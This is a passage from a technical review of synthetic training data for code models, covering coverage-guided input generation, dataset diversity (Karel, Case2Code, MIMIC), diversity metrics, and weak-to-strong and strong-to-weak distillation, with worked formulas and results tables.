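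A prompt can also name the missing branch. For `limit`, it might be "No input so far has made the function return 100 from its second condition. Write one that does." *The Path Not Taken* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this skill, in which a model has to change an input so that a program takes a particular branch, without running the program. In a data pipeline, the interpreter can immediately check whether the new input reaches the branch. Each missing branch requires at least one more request to the model, and some branches can't be reached by any input.

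Results for this method vary. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) reports that telling models which path to follow through real software raised line coverage for every model compared, though sometimes only slightly. The main obstacle was that many tests didn't run. *Fuzzwise* (2025) describes a variant in which a model predicts the coverage of each new input instead of measuring it. This could help when programs run slowly, but Case2Code's functions took about a hundredth of a second, so a prediction would take longer than running the function and could be wrong.

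Selection by coverage, which keeps only the inputs that run new lines of code, can be used with any of these methods. It takes little work beyond generating and running more inputs, but it can only choose from inputs that the methods have already produced.

Keeping only inputs that add coverage can also discard useful ones. Once 3, 250 and -5 are in the record for `limit`, 42 adds no coverage. But without 42, the examples also fit a function that returns 3 for every number from 0 to 100. A developer who wants records for program induction could instead keep an input if it rules out a wrong program that fits the earlier pairs. This requires plausible wrong programs, which a model would probably have to write.

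## Diversity of programs, inputs and prompts, and failure outside the training distribution

A dataset of program records can vary in its programs, their inputs, and the wording of the tasks. Adding more examples doesn't necessarily add variety in any of these, since even a million records of sorting functions cover only sorting.

Suppose a developer trains a student to predict what sorting functions return, but the input writer proposes only lists that are already sorted, such as [1, 2, 3]. The interpreter returns each list unchanged. Every record is correct, but the student can bring its training loss close to zero by copying the input. It will then do very well on a test from the same pipeline and fail on [3, 1, 2]. Training on ten times as many records from the same input writer would only reinforce the copying.

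### A robot on unfamiliar grids

Neural networks developed habits of this kind before language models wrote any inputs. Shin, Kant and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis*, studied a network that writes programs in Karel, a small teaching language. A Karel program steers a robot around a grid of at most 16 by 16 cells, each of which can contain a wall or up to nine markers. The program can make the robot move, turn, and pick up or put down a marker, and it can use loops and conditions. The network receives five pairs of grids, each showing the grid before and after a run. It has to write a program that reproduces all five pairs and also works on a sixth it hasn't seen.

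Shin and colleagues rebuilt Bunel and colleagues' 2018 network and trained it on the original data, which consisted of randomly generated programs and grids. The network was right 73.5% of the time on the test set that came with this data. They then replaced the test grids but kept the programs. They made all grid sizes, proportions of walls and markers, and numbers of markers per cell about equally likely, and checked that running each program on its five grids reached every branch. Accuracy fell to 27.9% on the new grids.

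The number of markers per cell made the most difference. When 85% of the cells had markers, and most of those had eight or nine, the network was right 0.04% of the time. Picking up a marker works the same way whether a cell has one or nine, so the network had learned something much narrower than the rules of the language.

The network also failed on unfamiliar programs. Its accuracy was 0.64% on programs with one loop inside another, which were rare in the training data. It did badly on some very easy programs too. It solved 99.2% of the test set's programs that contained only actions, with no loops or conditions. But when Shin and colleagues made their own programs of this kind, it solved 73% of those with eight actions and only 16% of those with one. The original developers had removed all programs with fewer than two actions or without a move. Adding 20,000 action-only programs of each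 length from 1 to 20 to the training data raised the scores only to 78% and 20%, so this filter was at most part of the cause.

### Evening out chosen features

To correct such gaps, Shin and colleagues choose a feature of the examples and discard common values until all values are about equally frequent. A random generator proposes an example $s$, and the method keeps it with probability

$$g(s) = \frac{\min_x P(x) + \varepsilon}{P(\nu(s)) + \varepsilon}$$

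where $\nu(s)$ is the value of the feature in $s$, $P(x)$ is how often the generator produces the value $x$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that trades evenness for speed.

For example, suppose 80% of the generated programs have no loop, 15% have one and 5% have two. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the method keeps one in 16 of the programs without a loop, a third of those with one loop and all of those with two. This makes the three groups equal in size but discards 85% of the programs. With $\varepsilon = 0.025$, the method discards 81%, and the three groups make up 39%, 34% and 27% of the programs that remain.

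Shin and colleagues retrained the Karel network on the same programs, but with grids whose features were more evenly distributed. They tested it on 12 sets of grids, each with a narrow range of features, and it scored between 57% and 80%. On the grids where the original network had scored 0.04%, the retrained network scored 69%.

The gain on problems written by people was less clear. Of 36 exercises from programming courses, the first network solved four and the retrained one seven. Many of these exercises come with a single pair of grids, whereas both networks had always trained with five pairs. When Shin and colleagues varied the number of pairs during training, both networks improved, solving 12 and 11 exercises respectively, but the more even grids no longer gave any advantage. The grids in the exercises resembled the original training data, so there was little for the more even grids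 to correct.

In a second experiment, called Calculator, a network read an arithmetic expression such as `5+4*(2+3)` and predicted the last digit of the result. Shin and colleagues generated training expressions in two common ways, and the resulting networks scored 83.8% and 78.3% on a mixture of four kinds of expression. Evening out one feature of the training expressions at a time, such as their length or the depth of their parentheses, raised these scores by an average of 2.8 and 5.0 points. The improvement was consistent but much smaller than in Karel, perhaps because arithmetic expressions vary in fewer ways.

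### Searching for the examples a network gets wrong

Evening out the features requires someone to guess which ones matter, and it works poorly when programs reject many inputs. Suh and Timen (2020), in *Creating Synthetic Datasets via Evolution for Neural Program Synthesis*, tried it on the language from *DeepCoder*, whose programs process lists of whole numbers. A program that removes the odd numbers from a list and returns the first one left can't accept a list containing only odd numbers. With so many invalid inputs, the method brought the features only 11% closer to an even distribution, by a standard measure of distance, compared with more than 90% in Karel.

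Suh and Timen instead searched for inputs on which the network failed. They started with random limits on the size of the numbers and the length of the lists, and tested the network on 100 problems within each set of limits. They kept the limits that gave the worst results, varied them slightly and repeated the process. They then added problems from the worst range to the training data, retrained the network and searched again, for 20 rounds.

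They used the same search to test the finished networks. On the worst range it found for each network, the one trained on evened-out features solved 9% of problems and the one trained by searching solved 81%. This comparison favours the second network, because the same kind of search had chosen its training data. The search also missed the true worst case, since the second network solved only 70% of a separate set of problems with numbers from 1 to 10.

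Two sets that imitate the small positive numbers people tend to use in examples provide better evidence. On the shortest programs, the network trained by searching solved 70.0% and 75.4% of the two sets, while the one trained on evened-out features solved 62.0% and 60.2%.

In Karel the two methods tied, at about 62.5% on rebuilt versions of the 12 narrow test sets. The original training method scored 29.6% on these sets, much better than the 10.7% that Shin and colleagues had reported. Suh and Timen couldn't reproduce the lower figure and suspect that the earlier network had trained badly. If so, the ordinary test set didn't reveal the problem, because their network and the earlier one both scored about 73% on it. Both remedies lowered the score on that test set, to 60.7% for the network trained on evened-out features and 62.6% for the one trained by searching.

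### Prompt templates and losses on MBPP

Case2Code takes its programs from public code, which varies far more than random Karel programs. The wording of its tasks varies much less, because Shao and colleagues wrote only about ten templates. They fine-tuned one copy of InternLM2-7B on tasks written with these templates and another on tasks written with a single template. The two models did about equally well on new Case2Code problems, but the one trained on several templates was much better at other code-writing tasks.

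Ten templates weren't enough to prevent losses elsewhere. The table compares each model before training, after training on Case2Code alone, and after training on a mixture of half Case2Code, a quarter general text and a quarter ordinary code.

| Model and training | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B, before | 39.0 | 33.4 | 56.8 | 54.1 |
| Case2Code alone | 43.3 | 40.9 | 54.5 | 40.6 |
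| Mixture | 47.6 | 37.2 | 58.4 | 45.6 |
| LLaMA3-8B, before | 35.4 | 20.1 | 59.1 | 45.1 |
| Case2Code alone | 43.2 | 39.0 | 50.6 | 35.1 |
| Mixture | 47.6 | 40.9 | 55.6 | 41.1 |

After training on Case2Code alone, LLaMA3-8B and InternLM2-7B both improved on HumanEval and got worse on MBPP+. Training on the mixture recovered 6 of the 10 points LLaMA3-8B had lost on MBPP+, and 5 of the 13.5 that InternLM2-7B had lost.

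InternLM2-7B's loss on MBPP+ may be smaller than it looks. Its starting score of 54.1 could be an error, because it is only 2.7 points below the model's MBPP score, while every other model in the paper scores at least 6 points lower on the stricter test. On ordinary MBPP, the model lost only 2.3 points, and the mixture more than made up for the loss. An earlier version of the model, InternLM2-7B-Base, lost nothing on MBPP+ (40.3 before and 40.4 after). The evidence for a real loss comes mainly from LLaMA3-8B, which got worse on both tests.

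The test format may explain why scores on the two benchmarks moved in opposite directions. For these models, four solved examples came before each MBPP problem but none before HumanEval problems. A student trained only on Case2Code prompts may have become worse at using solved examples. Mixing in ordinary instructions avoided the problem. LLaMA3-8B scored 53.1 on MBPP+ after training on Case2Code and instructions together, and 47.9 after training on the instructions alone.

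Gupta and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained models on code that other models had rewritten. A mixture with no raw code scored 38.6 on MBPP, against 58.7 for raw code alone. Making raw code 20% of the mixture raised the score to 52.9, so the rewritten text lacked something that MBPP requires. On HumanEval, the rewritten data did better. One pass through the varied mixture scored 46.3, while five passes through a smaller set of raw code scored 31.1. Both runs used about 600 billion tokens, so repeating the same files was a poor substitute for new kinds of text.

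### Contest problems retold as stories

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), from Peking University and Alibaba, varied the wording much further in *The Imitation Game*. Their method, MIMIC, turns programming-contest problems into exam questions about everyday situations. They started with 10,008 problems from the contest site Codeforces, each with a solution that had passed the site's tests. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model reduced each problem to its core and combined it separately with 20 different passages from educational web pages, which gave about 200,000 questions.

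In one contest problem, a code represents the digits 0, 1 and 2 as ".", "-." and "--". The model paired it with a passage about the French town of Épinal. In the resulting question, a library is digitising old telegraph records from the town's textile trade and needs to decode a message. The algorithm is unchanged, so the original solution still gives the answer.

The numbers that come with such a story are often too easy. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the web pages and partly to the model, which tends to choose simple numbers. They therefore had the model read the solution, identify the conditions that change its behaviour, and write 20 more inputs per problem at three levels:

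- Level A has five very small inputs that check basic behaviour.
- Level B has five inputs aimed at particular branches or special cases.
- Level C has ten random inputs that follow patterns such as alternating values or one extreme value, with at most about 50 items and no number above 100,000.

In one problem, the input is a string of a's, b's, c's and question marks, where each question mark can stand for any of the three letters. The program counts how often "a", "b" and "c" appear in that order across all possible strings. A level A input is "a?c" and a level B input is "???". Level C includes long random strings that are about 70% question marks. The model then works each new input into the story and changes any details that depend on it.

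The level of the input can matter more than the difficulty of the algorithm. On level A inputs, a model answered 51.8% of the easiest problems and 48.4% of the hardest correctly. On level C inputs, the scores were 42.8% and 28.0%, and on Codeforces' own test inputs they were 52.4% and 24.1%. A student model that practises only on tiny inputs therefore gets little extra difficulty from harder algorithms.

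Zhang and colleagues also tested how the wording affects a Qwen3 model without any further training:

| Form of the question | Right answers | Answers in which the model tried to write code |
|---|---|---|
| Original contest problem | 23.8% | 38.7% |
| Core of the problem only | 34.4% | 29.9% |
| Story | 42.2% | 0.7% |
| Question written freely by a model | 61.8% | 0.8% |

They conclude that the contest format prompts the model to recall code it has seen before instead of working out the answer. This can explain only a small part of the difference, because the model was right on just 27.2% of the original problems where it wrote no code, compared with 42.4% for stories. The stories may simply have contained easier numbers. The 61.8% for freely written questions fits the claim that models choose simple ones when nothing constrains them.

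For the training experiments, Zhang and colleagues put the same test inputs into the raw contest problems, without the stories. The table shows average scores for Qwen3-4B:

| Training | General reasoning | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9 | 64.2 |
| Fine-tuning on raw problems | 45.1 | 43.4 |
| Fine-tuning on MIMIC | 61.6 | 65.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on raw problems | 56.5 | 65.1 |
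| Reinforcement learning on MIMIC | 62.7 | 69.0 |

Fine-tuning on raw problems did severe damage, but comparing it with fine-tuning on MIMIC may not be fair. Half of the MIMIC fine-tuning data was ordinary mathematics, which Zhang and colleagues added because fine-tuning on a single source makes models forget other skills. They don't say whether they also added it to the raw problems. In the reinforcement-learning runs, which are easier to compare, training on raw problems lowered general reasoning scores by 2.4 points, while training on MIMIC raised them by 3.8.

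Much of that rise comes from tests that resemble the training data. The general-reasoning average includes a test of new MIMIC questions and DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic on numbers in a passage. On the other four tests, the average is 65.5 without training, 66.7 after reinforcement learning on MIMIC's stories and 63.2 after the same training on raw contest problems. MIMIC still does better than the raw problems, but its benefit over no training shrinks to about a point.

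The paper also compares MIMIC with earlier methods. Two of these, CoE and TeaR, have the same scores as raw problems on every benchmark, so their results don't count as separate evidence.

It is also hard to tell from a higher reasoning score whether training on code taught the student how programs run. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* describes 3,331 experiments with training data in ten programming languages, some of it deliberately damaged. Models trained on corrupted code with misleading content remained competitive as long as the code kept its surface patterns.

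### From short functions to real software

*Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* describes a benchmark that measures how well skill on short functions transfers to more complex programs. It rates programs on nine features, such as nested loops, calls to outside packages and variables with many parts. A program counts as complex if it ranks in the top quarter on at least six features. No problem from the four earlier benchmarks in the comparison, which include CRUXEval and HumanEval, met this standard, so all the complex programs come from real software projects.

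Five models from 2025, each tested in two versions, predicted 72.3% of outputs correctly for the simpler programs and 36.1% for the complex ones. Their accuracy at predicting inputs fell from 65.6% to 28.2%. Meta's CWM had trained on traces of more than 120 million functions, but its output accuracy fell from 69.6% to 34.0%, about as much as the other models' did.

These drops come from difficulty as well as unfamiliarity, since a long program with many nested objects is harder to follow even for a model that has trained on similar ones. The scoring also contributes, because an answer counts as right only if every value in it is right. When the benchmark gives credit for each correct value, the drop for inputs shrinks from 37 points to 17, while the drop for outputs hardly changes.

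An older benchmark, *CodeSense* (Roy, Chen and colleagues, 2025), separates the difficulty of unfamiliar code from that of long code. Its programs come from 744 real projects in Python, C and Java, and some questions concern only one to three lines. None of the 14 models tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025, predicted more than half of the results for single lines of Python. Arithmetic and calls to library functions were the hardest, and adding the library's definitions to the prompt didn't help much. These models are now far out of date, but their failures on single lines can't be due to program length.

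### Measuring diversity

A developer can measure how evenly a dataset covers a feature by its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x)$$

which is highest when all values are equally common. In the earlier example, where 80%, 15% and 5% of programs had zero, one and two loops, the entropy is 0.88 bits. An even split would give 1.58.

*Formal Disco* (2026) applies this to programs that come with computer-checked proofs of correctness. The system favours new programs that increase the entropy of four features, including the size of each method and the arrangement of its loops. The entropy tended to rise from round to round, even though the model was training on its own output, which usually reduces variety. As with Shin and colleagues' method, someone has to choose the features. In the sorted-list example, entropy would reveal the problem only if one feature was whether a list is in order.

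Other measures don't require a choice of features. *CodeEvo* (2025) represents the content of each example as a list of numbers and calculates the average similarity between examples. By this measure, its model-written tasks and programs were about as varied as a dataset derived from human code. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) measures the variety of words in ordinary text. Human answers scored 89.2 and model answers 79.6, with no significant difference between small, medium and large models. If the same holds for program inputs, using a larger model to write them won't by itself make them more varied.

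Several results connect these measures to what students learn. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) compares sets of synthetic mathematics problems that a model generated from 0.1% to 10% of an existing training set, along with a reference set that used all of it. The measured diversity of each set correlated with the score of a small model trained on it. For code, *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) compares ways of choosing varied files from a large collection. Almost all of them produced models that predicted code better than models trained on a random selection.

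The connection can be much weaker. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) reports on 112 ways of generating text to train detectors of unwanted model behaviour, such as flattery. The usual quality scores predicted the detectors' performance more consistently when combined with a diversity measure, but the correlation never exceeded 0.49. The combined score therefore accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in results, and a developer would still have to train a student and test it on unfamiliar problems.

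## Learning from a weaker model

A weak teacher can supply useful training data for a stronger student. The student can also learn the teacher's mistakes, and how many it learns depends on what the teacher contributes to each example.

### What passes from teacher to student

Python's `round` function rounds a half to the nearest even number, so `round(2.5)` returns 2. Suppose a weak model predicts 3, and a developer uses this model to help train a stronger one. It could contribute in four ways:

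- It proposes 2.5 as an input. The interpreter supplies the output, 2, so the mistake doesn't enter the data. The model's weakness matters only if it never proposes a number ending in .5.
- It writes the answer. The student trains on "3".
- It writes a rationale. The student trains on "3" and also on a false rule, such as "halves always round up", which it may apply to other numbers.
- It assigns probabilities, such as 0.9 to "3" and 0.1 to "2". The student learns that 3 is more likely, but also that 2 is the main alternative.

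Researchers have used "weak-to-strong" for all of these, although the first carries much less risk than the others.

### The two labels of Case2Code

The two versions of the Case2Code paper label its method in opposite ways. In the introduction to the first version, Shao and colleagues wrote that their method doesn't need powerful models, "resulting in a strong-to-weak distilling process". In the second, they described "the possibility of a weak-to-strong learning paradigm". The first label was probably a slip, because a later part of the first version already mentions "weak-to-strong supervision".

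Neither "weak-to-strong" nor "strong-to-weak" describes the whole pipeline. InternLM2-7B wrote the inputs, so a student with 20 billion parameters learns the choice of inputs from a weaker model, while a student with 1.8 billion learns it from a stronger one. No model is the teacher for the outputs or the responses. In the experiment on model size, a quarter of the training mixture was ordinary strong-to-weak distillation, because it came from WizardCoder's instruction data, which powerful commercial models had written.

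The experiment trained three models from the InternLM2 series on this mixture:

| Student | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ | Case2Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8B | 32.3 | 29.9 | 43.6 | 24.3 | 27.8 |
| 7B | 64.6 | 56.7 | 63.4 | 52.4 | 42.2 |
| 20B | 73.1 | 65.2 | 77.4 | 55.4 | 46.0 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that the data "consistently enhances" students of different sizes. The table can't show this, because it has no scores for the 1.8B and 20B models trained on the instruction data alone. Only the 7B model has this baseline, a HumanEval score of 49.4. Larger models usually write better code even without Case2Code. In the same paper, three sizes of Code Llama not trained on it scored 37.8, 42.7 and 51.8 on HumanEval, from smallest to largest.

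The last column is more informative. Instruction data alone left the 7B model at 6.2% on the Case2Code test, and GPT-4, which is much better at programming than any of these students, scored 43.6%. The 20B model reached 46.0%, so it almost certainly learned the task from the records. It also beat the 7B student on every test, so using inputs from a 7B model didn't limit it to that model's level. Whether the records made the 20B model better at writing code from descriptions has not been tested.

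### Weak supervisors and cheap data generators

The phrase "weak-to-strong" became common after Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They were concerned that people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. To simulate this, they had a small model label examples and trained a larger model on the labels. Here the weak model supplies the answers, so its mistakes do enter the data. The larger models still tended to outperform their supervisors, though they usually did worse than models trained on correct labels.

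Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, write the measure that Burns and colleagues used, called performance gap recovered, as

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{R_{\text{teacher}} - R_{\text{student}}}{R_{\text{teacher}} - R_{\text{direct}}}$$

where each $R$ is an error rate, and $R_{\text{direct}}$ is that of the strong model trained on correct answers. If the teacher is wrong 40% of the time, the student 25% and the directly trained model 10%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

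A student can outperform its teacher partly because it already has much of the ability from its earlier training. The labels then serve mainly to identify the task, and fairly inaccurate labels can be enough for that.

Bansal and colleagues (2024) used weak models for a more practical reason, which is that they need less compute. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* compares data generators given equal compute. A model a third of the size can write about three solutions to a problem with the compute the larger one needs to write one. Suppose the larger model solves 40% of problems and the smaller one 25%. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the smaller model's three is right is $1 - 0.75^3$, or 58%. The developer keeps only solutions that end in the correct answer, so the weaker model provides usable data for more problems.

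Bansal and colleagues found that student models often learned more from the weaker model's data, even though more of its solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The method depends on knowing the right answers, which the interpreter provides for program records.

### Errors that average out and errors that stay

A student can get rid of some of its teacher's errors by training on enough examples. Suppose a teacher estimates a number many times, and each estimate equals the true value plus a fixed bias $b$ and a random error with variance $\sigma^2$. The student that best fits $n$ independent estimates predicts their average, and its expected squared error is

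$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With $b = 2$ and $\sigma = 10$, this is 5 for 100 estimates and 4.01 for 10,000. The random part has almost disappeared, but no amount of data will bring the error below 4.

The same applies to a model's answers. Suppose a teacher returns the correct answer, 2, for `round(2.5)` in 60% of its attempts and various other numbers in the rest. A student that learns these frequencies and picks the most likely answer will always return 2. If the teacher instead returns 3 in 90% of its attempts, the student will always return 3, which is wrong.

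Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, prove a stronger result for regression (fitting a numerical function to data). Their teacher uses a standard method that smooths the data by a fixed amount, set too high. They construct problems in which the error of a student that matches this teacher stays above a fixed level, no matter how many examples the teacher trained on or how well the developer tunes the student.

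As a remedy, they also propose having the teacher predict the student's errors on examples with known answers, rather than the answers themselves. The student corrects itself by the predicted amount, and the two steps repeat. If a teacher's estimates are always 20% too small and the true value is 10, a student that copies the teacher learns 8 and stays there. Under the new method, a student that starts at 0 has an error of 10, which the teacher estimates as 8, so the student moves to 8. The remaining error is 2, which the teacher estimates as 1.6, so the student moves to 9.6, and then to 9.92. It keeps approaching 10 because the teacher's bias, though still 20%, applies to a smaller error each time.

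On the problems where the copying student stops improving, this student's error shrinks towards zero as the data grows, about as fast as any method could make it. Simulations with small neural networks showed the same pattern. With program records, a developer would need this method only for rationales. But rationales are not numbers, and there is usually no record of correct reasoning from which to calculate the student's errors.

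Wu and colleagues analyse the sources of the two kinds of error in a model where the answer is a weighted sum of features. Suppose the true answer is $3a + 2b$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent features with mean 0 and variance 1. The teacher can detect only $a$, so its best prediction is $3a$. A student that can detect both features would learn the full rule from correct answers, but from this teacher it learns only $3a$. Its average squared error is 4 even with infinite data. In general, the student never learns the parts of the answer that it could represent but its teacher could not.

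The teacher's random error behaves differently. A teacher trained on limited data also picks up accidental patterns, spread over many features. The student copies these patterns fully in the features it has already learned from the teacher, but only faintly in the rest. If the task depends on a few features that the student learns early, stopping training early can give it most of the useful signal and little of the noise. In the simulations, the best student stopped partway through training.

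Wu and colleagues prove that such a student outperforms its teacher, given enough teacher-labelled examples. However, they assume that the teacher's features can represent the task, which rules out the permanent kind of error. A weak language model that has never learned how Python rounds halves doesn't meet this condition.

### Twenty-four teachers and one student

*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) reports the most systematic test with language models. It covers pretraining, the initial training on ordinary text. Lu and Liu trained teachers of four sizes (0.7, 1.7, 3.8 and 8 billion parameters) on six amounts of text, from 10 to 300 billion tokens. They then used each of these 24 teachers to help train a new student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of educational web pages.

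The student learned from the web pages and the teacher at once. Its loss was

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{text}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{teacher}}$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ is the usual $-\log p$ for the token that actually came next, and $L_{\text{teacher}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. With $\alpha = 0$ the student ignores the teacher, and with $\alpha = 1$ it ignores which token came next.

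The effect of $\alpha$ on a teacher's mistakes is easy to calculate. If $r$ is the true probability of a token and $q$ is the teacher's, the student with the lowest expected loss assigns it

$$(1-\alpha)\,r + \alpha\,q$$

For `round(2.5)`, the true probability of "3" is 0, but the weak teacher might assign it 0.9. A student trained with $\alpha = 0.2$ would approach 0.18 for "3" and 0.82 for "2", so its most likely answer would still be right. With $\alpha = 1$, it would approach 0.9 for "3".

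Given unlimited text, then, a student would do best without any teacher. With limited text, a teacher can help because its probabilities, though biased, are less noisy than the text itself. The token that actually came next is an unbiased sample, but it is only one of many that could have followed. Program outputs have less of this noise because usually only one answer is possible.

Lu and Liu compared each student with one that had no teacher but saw the same text in the same order. They measured how well it predicted new text of the same kind, how well it predicted 11 other collections (including code, mathematics and news), and how many questions it answered correctly on 15 multiple-choice tests. For text they used perplexity, which is the exponential of the average $-\log p$. A perplexity of 12 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.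 The table shows relative improvements for nine of the teachers:

| Teacher's size and training tokens | Same kind of text | Other text | Multiple-choice tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B, 10 billion | -2.9% | -3.2% | -0.5% |
| 0.7B, 30 billion | -1.2% | -0.5% | +1.3% |
| 0.7B, 50 billion | -0.3% | +1.6% | +0.7% |
| 0.7B, 300 billion | +0.9% | +4.4% | +1.5% |
| 1.7B, 10 billion | -1.4% | -1.1% | -0.4% |
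| 1.7B, 50 billion | +1.0% | +3.5% | +1.5% |
| 1.7B, 300 billion | +3.3% | +7.6% | +4.3% |
| 8B, 30 billion | +3.2% | +5.4% | +4.3% |
| 8B, 300 billion | +4.0% | +7.2% | +2.8% |

Teachers of the two smallest sizes made the student worse on all three measures when they had been trained on only 10 billion tokens. But Lu and Liu also tested a 0.7B teacher trained on 30 billion tokens, which was smaller than the student and had been trained on less text. It raised the student's test scores by 1.3% but made the student 1.2% worse at predicting text like its own training data.

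That 1.3% is weak evidence. The student without a teacher got 40.1% of the test questions right, so the gain is about half a percentage point, and chance differences between training runs can be larger. Lu and Liu trained two 3.8B models on 50 billion tokens, one as a teacher and one as a baseline, and the main difference was the random seed. The models scored 42.9% and 42.2%, a relative difference of 1.7%. Using the same text order for the student and its baseline removes some of this chance variation, but probably not all.

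The choice of $\alpha$ also makes the results look better than they are. Lu and Liu tried six values for each teacher and reported the best one separately for each kind of evaluation, so one row of the table can combine scores from different students. For the 0.7B teacher trained on 30 billion tokens, the best value was 0.2 every time, so its three scores come from one student. But the 1.3% is still the best of six attempts, chosen using the same test scores that were reported.

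The improvement on other text is more convincing, because it grew steadily as the 0.7B teacher trained on more tokens. Even after 300 billion tokens, this teacher was slightly worse at predicting text than the student trained without a teacher, yet it improved the student's predictions on the other collections by 4.4%.

Those gains were uneven. With the 0.7B teacher trained on 50 billion tokens, the student got 6.8% better at predicting a collection of documented code and 3.9% better at predicting the text of HumanEval, but hardly changed on Wikipedia or general web pages. With the teacher trained on 30 billion tokens, the student got 3.8% worse on HumanEval. The HumanEval figures measure how well the student predicted the text of the problems and solutions, not whether it could solve the problems.

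Weak teachers helped only when the student relied on them a little. When the student relied entirely on the 0.7B teacher trained on 30 billion tokens ($\alpha = 1$), it became 32% worse on the same kind of text, 44% worse on other text and 4.5% worse on the tests. The best $\alpha$ was generally higher for better teachers, as one would expect if a weaker teacher's probabilities are more biased.

The largest and longest-trained teachers were not the best. Of the teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the 1.7B teacher raised test scores by 4.3%, the 3.8B teacher by 3.5% and the 8B teacher by 2.8%. This ranking depends partly on how Lu and Liu chose $\alpha$. When they chose a single value for each teacher, the 1.7B teacher's gain fell to 3.2% and the other two tied at 2.8%. But with either method, the 8B teacher's benefit to test scores fell from 4.3% to 2.8% as its training grew from 30 to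 300 billion tokens. Its benefit to other text peaked at 8.9% after 100 billion tokens, then fell to 7.2%.

Weak teachers had similar effects on larger students. With a 0.7B teacher and 50 billion training tokens for each model, an 8B student got 3.2% worse on the same kind of text and 1.4% better on other text, and its test results barely changed. The benefit remained with longer training. When the 0.7B teacher and the 1.7B student each trained on 300 billion tokens, the student improved by 2.4% on other text.

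To see where the changes came from, Lu and Liu grouped the true next tokens by whether they were in the top ten predictions of the teacher and of the student trained without a teacher. About 68% were in both models' top ten. On the 2% to 5% that were only in the teacher's top ten, the perplexity of the student trained with the teacher improved by 30% to 40%. On the 2% to 4% that were only in the other student's top ten, it worsened by 55% to 65%. Lu and Liu conclude that the teacher passes on new information in the first case and misleads the student in the second.

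Part of this pattern would probably appear without any teaching. The second group consists of tokens on which the untaught student did well, sometimes by luck. A model trained from a different seed would tend to do worse on those tokens. Sorting the tokens in the same way for two untaught students would show how much of the effect is due to luck.

### Teaching with the difference between two weak models

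If a weak teacher's own answers are too poor to copy, the difference between two weak models may still be useful. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, take a better and a worse model, both smaller than the student, and use the change from one to the other to construct a new teacher. The probability that this teacher gives to each token is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}} \cdot \left(\frac{\pi^{+}}{\pi^{-}}\right)^{\beta}$$

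where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability from the student as it was before this training, $\pi^{+}$ and $\pi^{-}$ are those from the better and worse small models, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. The student then trains on its own solutions, as in the second step of Qwen3's distillation, but with the constructed teacher in place of a larger model.

Suppose the student gives "2" a probability of 0.4 and "3" a probability of 0.6 for `round(2.5)`. The better small model gives them 0.3 and 0.7, and the worse one 0.1 and 0.9. All three models give the wrong answer, "3", the higher probability, and copying either small model would make the student worse. But the better small model gives "2" three times the probability that the worse one does, so with $\beta = 1$ the constructed teacher gives "2" a probability of 0.72.

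Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with three kinds of pair. The table shows average scores on four mathematics competitions and three coding benchmarks:

| Pair of small models | Mathematics: pair | Mathematics: student | Coding: pair | Coding: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B after and before reinforcement learning | 48.8 and 14.9 | 17.0 to 51.8 | 61.5 and 54.8 | 57.6 to 60.9 |
| 4B and 0.6B | 14.9 and 1.7 | 17.0 to 23.0 | 54.8 and 18.8 | 57.6 to 58.8 |
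| 4B with a correct and a wrong hint | 14.9 without hints | 17.0 to 18.4 | 54.8 without hints | 57.6 to 58.7 |

In the first row, which shows the largest gain, reinforcement learning had made the 4B teacher far better at mathematics than the 8B student, so the teacher was smaller but not weaker. Training the student directly towards the teacher's probabilities raised its mathematics score to 46.5. Using the difference instead raised the score about five points further and took the student past its teacher. The practical advantage is that a developer can save money by running reinforcement learning on the small model and passing the result on to the large one.

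In the second row, both small models are weaker than the student, yet the student improved by 6 points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. Almost half of the mathematics gain comes from one competition, where the student's score rose from 9.0 to 20.1. In the third row, the small model is weak, but the correct hints come from known solutions, so some of the information comes from a better source than the model. Of the tokens that this pair favoured most, 16% were part of the final answer, compared with 4% of all tokens.

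Some of these gains may come from abilities the student already had. Yu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with its extended reasoning mode switched off, and training may have restored some of that reasoning. The student in the first row was trained only on mathematics, but its score on a set of difficult science questions also rose, from 38.9 to 56.5. It can't have learned much science from mathematics problems, so it more likely became better at using knowledge it already had.

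Taking the difference cancels mistakes that both small models make equally often, but not those that the better one makes more often. A very small model might give "2" and "3" equal probabilities, while a somewhat larger one has learned the common misconception about rounding and gives "3" a probability of 0.9. If the student starts with a probability of 0.6 for the correct answer, "2", the constructed teacher (again with $\beta = 1$) gives "3" a probability of 0.86.

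## Learning from a stronger model

Text from a stronger teacher is often better training data because it contains fewer mistakes, but researchers have repeatedly found students that learned less from the strongest available teacher than from a weaker one.

### Why a better teacher can produce a worse student

Suppose a program multiplies 47 by 38 and returns 1,786. A strong model's rationale may state "47 × 38 = 1,786" without intermediate steps. A small student that can't do this in one step might be able to calculate 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 8 = 376, then add the results. If the student trains on many rationales that leave these steps out, it learns to write down products without working them out.

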